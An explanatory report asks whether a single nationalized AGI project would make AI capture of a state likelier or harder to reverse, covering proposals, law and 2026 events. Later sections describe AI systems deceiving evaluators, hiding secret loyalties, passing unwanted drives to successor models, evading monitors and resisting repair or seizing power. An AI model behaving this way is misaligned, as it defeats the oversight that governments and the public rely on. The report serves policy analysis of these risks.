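# Would a Nationalized AGI Project Be a Single Point of Failure for AI Capture of a State?

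## What a nationalized AGI project and the capture of a state would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Private companies, most of them American, lead the attempt to build it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress urged the government to pursue AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A nationalized AGI project, or state project for short, is a single government-owned or government-directed effort to build AGI.

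Supporters of a state project mostly worry about rival countries and theft of the technology. The AI itself could also be a danger, because developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will pursue the aims they intended. If a country's only AGI has the wrong aims and works inside the government, people might lose control of the government along with the AI. An engineer would call such a project a single point of failure. Whether the label fits depends on what counts as a failure and on what the country would have instead of a state project.

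### From regulation to a state project

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees. It helps to picture five steps.

The lightest form of government involvement is regulation, where the government writes rules but companies still decide what to build. For example, a 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the order did not require companies to run any particular test. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

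A government can also become a part-owner of AI companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, writes that proposals for a public stake in AI have yet to come to fruition. A five percent holding would give the public a share of the profits but would not, on its own, let an official choose which model a company trains next.

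Soft nationalization goes further. The government controls AI companies through contracts, security rules, stakes or orders, without taking ownership. Officials might work permanently inside the laboratories, approve large training runs, vet customers, or have a say in who runs the company. Any one of these measures looks like ordinary regulation or procurement, but enough of them together can give the government control over most of the important decisions without changing who the shareholders are.

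A government might also favour one private firm, which would then get the classified data, the largest share of computing power and the military contracts. Its rivals would stay in business but fall behind. Investors would still own the firm, but it would be the state's only important supplier, and perhaps the only organization with enough skill to check its own products.

The last step is the state project itself, which Hastings-Woodhouse places at the extreme end of the range. The government could create one without buying any company. For example, if three companies all wanted chips for their next model, the president could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept contracts for national defence. Each company would then have to put its engineers to work on one government program, which would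 receive every new AI chip. The companies would keep their shareholders, offices and chatbots, but none could train a leading model of its own again because no chips would be left to buy. There would be one project instead of three, although the government would not have literally nationalized any company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this route and adds that lawyers would contest it, especially if Congress or the courts had not approved.

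The five steps combine how much the government controls with how many separate projects remain. Up to soft nationalization, control can rise while the number of projects stays the same. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organization that studies advanced AI, explicitly separates the two. A government that wants deep involvement for national security can get it through defence contracts and public-private partnerships while several projects keep running. The number of projects most directly affects whether there is a single point of failure. Control also matters because it affects how close an AI system gets to the army and the ministries.

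### Misalignment, capture and coups

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Those aims need not be sinister. In one of the best-known laboratory examples, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score, so a perfect score could not show which of the two the agent had learned.

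The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, uses the coin example to illustrate how a system can become misaligned by drawing the wrong general lesson from its training. A system can also become misaligned when its goal only approximates what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

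The coin agent was harmless because all it could do was move around a game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions that must all hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A system that moves a defence ministry's money has far more opportunity than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Experts disagree widely about how likely all three conditions are to occur together, and some consider it implausible.

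A state is captured when an AI system, rather than any person or lawful body, decides what the state's main institutions do. This can happen without a fight. Suppose a government hands its budgeting, intelligence analysis and military logistics to copies of one AI system, which tries to get itself more computing power because of some accident of training. Officials sign the plans it drafts, and when they want a second opinion they ask another copy. Ministers still give speeches and elections still take place, but the system decides where the money goes each year. An official who tries to change course finds that the forecasts, legal advice and staffing plans all weigh against the change. No human ordered any of this or benefits from it in particular.

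This definition is narrower than "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it concerns a single state. It is also looser, because loss of control in that report is by definition extremely hard or impossible to undo, while capture could last a week or a century. How easily people could end a capture is therefore a separate question.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of power by people who use AI systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a fictional example set in a state project. In 2030 the US government puts all leading AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has those systems build a secret loyalty into every later generation, a hidden disposition to serve him while appearing to serve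 everyone they should. Outside testers cannot find it because no other organization has AI as capable. The armed forces receive drones, tanks and communication networks that all carry the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

That is a coup that leaves a human in charge, because the robots would return to their depots if Reeves ordered them to.

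The systems might instead have only appeared loyal to Reeves, as they had to everyone else, while pursuing an aim that nobody gave them. The coup would go ahead just as before. Forethought's researchers think such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves, though they add that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. Reeves would have made the second seizure easier by sending home the researchers who might have noticed something wrong. The two cases would look identical, even to him, until he gave an order that conflicted with the systems' aim.

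Evidence that a state project would tempt its director to seize power does not show that it would help a misaligned AI system do so. Much of the published worry about putting AI development in one place concerns coups. Forethought guesses, with heavy hedging, that a single Western project would probably be bad because it would concentrate power in human hands. In the same note, it is agnostic about whether such a project would raise or lower the risk of AI takeover.

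### One pump or three

"Single point of failure" is an engineering term for a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. If a plant needs cooling water and has only one pump, that pump is a single point of failure, because nothing else in the plant can do its work when it stops. The usual remedy is to install three pumps, each able to supply all the water the plant needs. The plant then overheats only if all three are out at once, which will almost never happen if each pump rarely fails and the failures are independent.

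The word "independently" matters there. Suppose all three pumps draw their electricity from the same line. If a falling tree cuts the line, all three stop together and the plant could overheat. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. A textbook chapter, *Common cause failures*, lists other such causes, including vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance. It also warns that a reliability model that ignores shared causes can dangerously underestimate the risk, because a shared cause brings back the single point of failure that the spare parts should have removed. Such failures are common enough that *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) reviews two decades of them in the pumps of US nuclear plants alone.

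For AI, each project corresponds to a pump, and the power line to whatever the projects share, which might be training data, a method, a supplier or copied software. In Forethought's military example, a government buys autonomous weapons from several manufacturers so that no single manufacturer could subvert the whole arsenal. But if they all design their weapons with AI from one project, that project could still subvert everything they make.

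The pump analogy has one limit. When a pump breaks, it stops, and the spare pumps make up for it by running. A misaligned AI system keeps working, possibly very well, towards the wrong goal, so other projects help only if somebody can use them to notice the problem or stop the damage. Each additional project is another place where a dangerous system might appear, but it could also provide another way to contain one. Estimating how these two effects balance requires the probability models.

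### Two claims and a fair comparison

"A state project would be a single point of failure for AI capture" therefore contains two claims, and they need separate tests:

1. One state project makes the capture of the state more likely.
2. If capture happens, one state project makes it harder to reverse.

A nationalized AGI project could make capture less likely but harder to reverse. It might guard its systems well and move slowly enough to catch most faults, yet leave nobody outside with the skill or computing power to undo a capture that did occur. Several companies in a race might produce dangerous systems more often, while each had rivals able to expose it and offer a replacement. To reverse a capture, people would have to know it had happened, have a way to shut the system down, and be able to run the state's institutions without it. A state project could affect each of these conditions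 differently.

Both claims compare a state project with the alternative, which is easy to idealize. A country without a state project would have a handful of private companies that already keep a great deal to themselves, not dozens of open laboratories checking each other's work. When Forethought published its work on coups in April 2025, only three developers had ever led the scores on one demanding science test, and rising costs seemed likely to reduce the number of competitors further. Companies were already using new models internally for months before release, and no rule required them to tell the public what those models could do.

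Forethought expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but it expects a single project to become more entangled than any one of several would, partly because there is only one president, with limited time. One state project would therefore differ from several private ones only in degree in its secrecy and closeness to government. Having one developer instead of several independent ones may be a difference in kind, unless the private companies share so much that one failure could affect them all.

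A fair comparison between a state project and private companies would assume equally good oversight of each. A state project could be an unchecked monopoly, or it could face real scrutiny from people who do not answer to its leaders. Private companies could work under careful rules or useless ones. Forethought's researchers think these differences within each arrangement matter much more than the choice between them. That may be right, and it means an argument against a badly run state project counts against nationalization in general only if companies under an equally careless government would do better.

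### What could count as evidence

No government has yet built AGI and no AI system has captured a state, so the evidence for either claim is indirect. Probability models show exactly what follows from a set of assumptions about how projects fail, but someone has to choose the assumptions. Laboratory experiments on current AI models can test whether a hidden aim survives inspection, or whether models from different developers share the same faults. Law and current practice determine who may look inside a company or a classified program. This information is solid, though a new statute could change it. The history of secret state programs shows how real institutions behaved under pressure, with people in the positions that AI systems would fill. Scenarios can show whether each step in a path to capture follows from the one before, but estimates of how probable the path is, including experts'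 ratings, remain a matter of judgement.

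## What has been proposed and what governments had done by December 2026

Two groups have called for a state AGI project. One fears that China will steal American AI or overtake it, and wants something close to a defence program. The other objects to a few private owners holding such a powerful technology, and wants democratic control. By December 2026 neither group had got its project, but the US government had gained more influence over the leading AI companies than its published rules would suggest, some of it in secret.

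### A project for national security

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The chapter is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, because officials would step in once they saw AI as a decisive weapon, whatever anyone in San Francisco preferred. The leading labs would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power plants, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

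Private companies could still own much of the project. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He admits that this would be unusually private for such a dangerous weapon, since no company may possess a finished nuclear bomb. The government would direct the work through a chain of command. He wants Congress to inspect the project, suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, and hopes that allied countries would act as a further check. He wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about, but says that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. The project would be a full state project even if the government never bought a share, because the labs would merge.

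The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar program its top recommendation in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission wanted Congress to fund a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating. The executive branch would direct the work through those contracts, and the companies would presumably keep their owners. The recommendation included no arrangements for inspection. The commission compared the program to the Manhattan Project, but contracts with several companies could leave several projects running, which would be soft nationalization. Axios (2025), in its introduction to an interview with two commissioners, noted that neither the Trump administration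 nor Congress intended to regulate the AI industry much at the time.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives far more detail. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers, special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. They conclude that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which already has expertise in supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the specialists, including some inside government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving research day to day. The AI labs would therefore do the research in a public-private partnership, and private investors would pay for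 most of it in return for a share of the profits. The department would supervise the project and closely monitor security, control of the AI, and the chain of command.

Much of their advice on oversight draws on how nuclear weapons are controlled. Officials would have to define in advance which decisions are major and how many people must independently approve each one. They could delegate some urgent decisions to subordinates, as happens with some authority over nuclear weapons, but only within narrow limits. The project would also need a way to check the instructions people give its most dangerous models. This is harder than controlling a missile, because a missile crew chooses little more than a target and whether to fire, while a user can ask an AI system for almost anything.

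Harris and Harris also want the inspectors to speak directly with the project's researchers, because dozens of people in government and the labs told them that some companies' policy teams filter what officials learn. A researcher who thought a model was hiding something could tell the oversight team without going through her manager, and the law would protect her. The project would have to be able to halt if tests suggested that people could not control the next system. If a model became persuasive enough, no member of staff would be allowed to use it alone, because it might talk that person into something.

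These proposals address a misaligned system as well as a corrupt director, which is rare in this literature. But two other features of the plan would increase the risks. Harris and Harris think only a small group should know about the project's major decisions, because leaks would be damaging. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI development from its first day, and to quickly use its new AI capabilities in that effort. A role in offensive operations would give a misaligned system an early opportunity to do harm. The project would also have one main site. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between data centres in different states would be too vulnerable, so its computing power would have to be in one region.

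### Public ownership without an arms race

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that investors might decide the two companies will never make enough money. Leading models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when better ones appear, and free models are only slightly behind. If investors do decide this, Schneier and Sanders argue, the government should take over the failing companies and run them as public agencies.

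Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The part that develops new models would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The part that runs the data centres would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict price rules. The public could see how the models worked, and officials would limit large training runs according to their costs and benefits. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

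Schneier and Sanders want the agencies to make AI useful and to drop the goal of AGI, so in that respect their proposal is hardly an AGI project. It would not necessarily leave only one developer, because Google and Meta could carry on, and Schneier and Sanders allow for private labs that pay higher salaries. The proposal belongs at the state-owned end of the range, but it would create a single point of failure only if the private labs also disappeared.

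Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, set no such condition about markets. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on October 30, Ackerman (2026) argued that private owners should not hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government should use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. He sees this as a struggle over sovereignty that the people must win. Under his proposal, the public would own the companies, and their present owners would no longer direct them.

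A public owner would still have to appoint somebody to inspect the models. Schneier and Sanders would give Congress that job and favour openness, so the agencies they propose might face more outside scrutiny than the labs do now. If the government instead seized the companies and classified their work, they could face less scrutiny than they do now. Both approaches would count as nationalization, but a misaligned system would be much easier to overlook in a classified project.

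### The safety case for one project

The first part of the safety case concerns theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the lab's safeguards. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lab's own precautions hardly matter if its weights leak, because everyone's safety then depends on how careful the thief is. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, and one researcher said colleagues joked that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab. The accounts are anonymous and date from 2024 or earlier. Harris and Harris say that most labs have since improved their security somewhat, but they still doubt that a company could withstand a determined state.

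Unlike a company, a government could vet researchers as it vets intelligence officers, guard the data centre with soldiers, and send spies to find out who was planning to break in. Better security would also protect against tampering, because somebody who can reach a model to copy it might also be able to alter it to serve the wrong aims. Harris and Harris worry that data-centre components from China could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage.

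The second part is the authority to slow down. Suppose three labs are a few months apart and the leader's safety tests give ambiguous results. The leader could delay its next training run by three months to investigate, but the others would catch up, so its managers have a reason to read the results hopefully. If the three labs were one project, a single decision would delay all of them, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring it. Aschenbrenner describes almost exactly this choice and discusses using some of the country's lead for safety work. He doubts that regulators could do this, because he expects the situation to change every week while regulators take years to agree on a standard.

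Commercial pressure also affects which research gets done. Harris and Harris argue that companies mostly use today's control methods to protect their brands, for example by stopping a chatbot from saying something embarrassing. A company earns little from methods that would work on a superintelligence it has not yet built. In a state project, the government would pay for that work directly and set aside computing power and staff for it. Intelligence agencies could tell the project how close China was. If China were far behind, the government could choose not to build a superintelligence at all, a choice no single company in a race can make for everyone.

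The last part of the argument is public accountability, since voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. Aschenbrenner points out that the armed forces could already seize power, but that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders stop them, without private companies needing nuclear arsenals as a counterweight. He contrasts those institutions with the special boards that AI labs set up to restrain themselves, which in his view collapsed when first tested. Most of this argument is about coups, but it also applies to misaligned systems, because a public official who can demand answers about a model might learn of a fault that a private board would prefer not to know about.

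This is a serious argument that one project would be less likely to produce a dangerous system than several rushed companies with weak security. Its strength depends on whether the project would use its authority to slow down. The project's proponents mostly want to win a race with China. The commission put racing in the first line of its recommendation, Harris and Harris balance control against what they call an imperative for speed, and Aschenbrenner wants a director who will build AGI fast. Private companies compete with one another as well as with China, so a state project would remove one of two pressures to rush. The pressure from China could grow, however, if officials came to see every month's delay as a military risk.

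### Objections to secrecy and central control

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, once the Defense Department's chief AI officer, also want a huge national program, but not a secret one. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that a secret central project would concentrate it in a few people. They also expect such a project to destroy public trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's confidence partly because people associated it with weapons.

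Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo program as a model. It cost about as much as the Manhattan Project as a share of the economy, roughly 0.4 percent a year, but civilians ran it in public. An Apollo-style effort would pay for safety research, energy, education, practical uses of AI, and technical approaches that companies neglect. Chessen and Martell recommend funding these neglected approaches so that a Chinese breakthrough does not surprise the country, but the funding would also help against common-cause failure, because the country's AI systems would not all depend on one training method.

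In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to nearly every form of government control, including outright ownership, which he calls hard nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls soft. (In this report, soft nationalization means control without ownership.) He argues that officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop, whereas markets find good ideas by letting many people try and fail. He also fears for free speech, and would rather deal with AI's dangers through broad taxes and general rules.

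Chessen and Martell worry about the few people who would run a secret project, and Thierer about stagnation and political pressure. Neither objection is chiefly about AI systems taking control, but both bear on it. Secrecy would reduce the number of people who might notice a misaligned system, and officials who chose a single technical approach would leave fewer alternatives to it. Thierer's argument is weaker on safety, because competition removes products that customers dislike, and a misaligned system could please its customers for years.

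### What a president could legally do

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a firm fill defence contracts before any others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If a manufacturer has promised its next 100,000 AI chips to a cloud company, the government can put its own order first. The US-China commission wanted this kind of priority rating for AI supplies. The Act also lets the government collect information about an industry and lend money to expand production. The 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs relied on the Act.

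Turning several AI companies into one project would stretch the Act much further. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips might well qualify, but the power to compel a company to train a particular model is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a firm refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that limits on military use are among its regular terms, and the government would answer that national defence comes first.

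Another part of the Act lets companies cooperate for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Labs might use it to share chips or safety research, but it would be a weaker basis for the full merger that Aschenbrenner expects.

The Act has not contained a general power to requisition property since Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over a lab would therefore need some other authority, and the Supreme Court has ruled on one president's claim to have such authority.

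In April 1952, with a strike about to close the country's steel mills during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run them. The steel companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to do this. The Defense Production Act still allowed some seizures at the time, but the government had not followed the Act's procedure, which it considered too slow for the emergency. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

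A president who relied on an order alone to send officials to run OpenAI would face the same difficulty. Congress could remove it by passing a law, but the owners would then have a strong claim to payment, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. The confiscation without payment that Ackerman wants would also have to overcome that rule. *Youngstown* is thus a real obstacle to an open seizure, but it offers much less protection against contracts, priority orders and agreements that companies sign under pressure, which could also create a single project.

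### What the US government had done

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's forecasts as of May 2026, found that most of the technical predictions were doing well and most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project of the kind Aschenbrenner described. His forecast ran to 2027 or 2028, so the review could not yet show that he was wrong.

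In June 2026 President Trump spoke of taking stakes in AI companies, an idea OpenAI had been promoting. According to Tech Times, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, a plan Sam Altman had first suggested to the administration in early 2025. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to hold 50 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give it far more control than a holding of a few percent. With half the votes in three competing labs, the government could press them to cooperate or even combine. It would also share in the profits of companies it regulated.

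The Genesis Mission is a government-run science program that uses AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to train AI systems on them for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. It did not make AGI the goal or put the private labs under federal direction, so the mission is ordinary public research and falls short of even soft nationalization.

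The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic intruded much further into a company's affairs. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but the company wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The negotiations failed, and in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

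Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a law about risks in what the government buys.

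The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

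This was an attempt at soft nationalization through purchasing rules. The government tried to change Anthropic's terms by threatening its business, and Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars. The case also bears on the value of having several suppliers. A company with its own owners could refuse the military and take the government to court, which a laboratory inside a state project could hardly do. The Pentagon could remove Claude partly because other companies sold capable models, whereas if Claude had been the state's only advanced AI, removing it would have left the state with none.

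The majority of the judges in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform some military tasks. They were considering a company's deliberate choices, but a misaligned system could also leave an army dependent on AI whose behaviour it had not chosen and could not fully check. A state project would remove the risk from an outside company but not the risk from misalignment.

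Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, about rapid progress in the mathematics behind encryption. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the labs to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all the labs had paused. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than was publicly known, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several.

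OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though the companies saw no immediate threat. Unreleased models had found the weaknesses, and the companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. In his own statement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded them of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord".

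If VandeHei's report is right, the United States already had a form of soft nationalization that no published rule described. His account of the rejected models relies on unnamed sources, and he doesn't list the models or the reasons they were rejected. The episode gives some support to each side of the argument about the number of labs. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so a government that distrusted one lab's account could have compared it with the other's. But three competing companies and an intelligence agency kept the matter from the public for months, so having several private labs does not guarantee outside scrutiny.

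The proposed SAFE AI Act would openly place government inspectors inside the companies. In December 2026, *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, described it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast their capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. This would be soft nationalization by statute. It would give officials some of the authority to slow AI development that supporters of a state project want, while the labs continued to run separate projects.

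### Signs of a Chinese project

There is little public evidence of a comparable Chinese project. In 2025 Harris and Harris suggested that an announced investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they valued at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices, could be a first step towards a nationally coordinated attempt at superintelligence. But China would also need data centres if several labs were working separately.

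They also cited reports that DeepSeek, a leading private Chinese lab, had made some employees hand in their passports, and that local governments had told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Investors reportedly had to go through a provincial committee of the Communist Party before approaching the company. If the reports are accurate, the state tightly supervises a private firm that it values. This arrangement falls between soft nationalization and government favour for a private company, and it does not show that China has merged its labs or made AGI the goal of a single program.

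Harris and Harris expect that China would soon detect an American project from its enormous electricity use, then speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Chessen and Martell, who oppose a secret project, also fear that it would set off a militarized race. If they are right, a state project would start with more authority to slow down than any private lab has, but the race would soon leave it less time to use that authority.

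## The argument: how one state project could let a misaligned system take the state

For a misaligned system to capture a state, five things would have to happen:

1. Developers train a misaligned system.
2. They test it and conclude that it is sound.
3. National leaders come to trust its work and advice.
4. Officials put it to work in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the civil administration.
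5. People lose the ability to overrule it.

Because capture needs all five, a state project that made one of them much less likely could be safer overall, even if it made the others somewhat more likely.

### From a faulty model to a captured state

Private companies already leave much of AI development to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the overall direction and decided what to release. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worry about what they call a misalignment cycle. Suppose a model has picked up an unwanted drive to obtain computing power. Its developers ask it to prepare training data for its successor, and it selects data that passes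 the drive on. The successor is more capable and does the same for the next model.

Such a cycle could start at any of three competing companies, and competition would leave each of them less time to check for it. A single state project would reduce the number of places it could start to one, and would have more time to check if it used its authority to slow down. But if a cycle did start there, every later system in the country would descend from the faulty model, whereas if it started at one of three companies, the other two might still have sound models.

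*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds scenarios in which people lose control of AI only weakly plausible, though it recommends continued research. If this finding is right, capture is less likely under either arrangement, but it is still unclear which is safer.

Developers cannot yet rely on their tests to catch a misaligned model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. People also see very little of what the models do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and employees read about 50 of them. So a hidden fault could easily survive inside a private lab. Still, once a company releases a model, rivals, academics and customers can look for faults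 that its makers missed, whereas a classified state project might never release its best model.

Leaders would probably come to trust a capable system whether it came from a single state project or from one of several companies, because its work would be good. If a misaligned system forecast troop movements correctly for two years, they would trust it as much as an aligned one. With several companies, a president who had doubts could get a second opinion from another company's model, and a disagreement would be a reason to investigate. With a single project, the second opinion would come from a copy of the same model or a closely related one. The president's staff will also allow for a company's motive to praise its own product, but they may be less suspicious of a project director whom the president appointed.

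A state project would have a head start in getting its systems into government. Its staff would already have security clearances and its computers would already be on classified networks, while a company has to win a contract first and can later lose the business, as Anthropic did. A war scare would speed up government adoption in both cases. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars not fought between great powers make misaligned systems more likely to get into use, more likely to receive dangerous powers, and harder to detect. It concedes that there is less evidence for this than for the other dangers it studies.

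People might eventually be unable to overrule the system, either because it controls the weapons and networks they would need or because they no longer know how to run the state without it. A government with several suppliers could replace one of them, as the Pentagon could replace Claude, but a government that relied on one state project would have no replacement.

The argument rests mostly on the premise that a second developer with comparable AI would find a fault the first had missed, and that officials would listen in time. If that is true, a state project removes a safeguard. But the premise may be false, because the labs could all miss the same faults, or because nobody outside a lab ever sees its strongest models. In that case, three private companies offer little more protection than one state project, and the state project could be safer because it might allow more time for testing.

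### Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explained in some detail how developers might come to trust a misaligned system.

He guessed that leading capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before they were publicly announced. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, competitors, and anyone who could shut them down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding. An AGI project could be easier to hide than other recent secret projects, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

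A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the newest system was aligned, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on. Kokotajlo lists some of the decisions they might face. The system has behaved well so far, but it might be pretending. Researchers could retrain it in a way that would probably let them monitor its thinking, but retraining would take time and money and produce a weaker system. The military wants help with the next war, the lawyers want help with lawsuits, and the security team wants to know which employees are leaking.

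Kokotajlo argues that even leaders who cared only about themselves would tell the White House about the project. If they hadn't told the president and an employee exposed it, he might panic and shut it down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would see the same employee as a traitor, and his staff could help discredit her. He would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and he would hesitate to call in many outside experts because any of them could leak.

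Under those conditions, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its makers believe is aligned. Some alignment faults don't lead the system to interfere when people try to find and repair them. Others lead it to hide the problem or resist repair, and one such fault could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than people and has wide access. He compares this with SpaceX, whose engineers simulated the Starship rocket in detail before each launch, yet launches still went wrong repeatedly. SpaceX could fix the fault and try again, but an AI system that hid its faults might not allow a second attempt.

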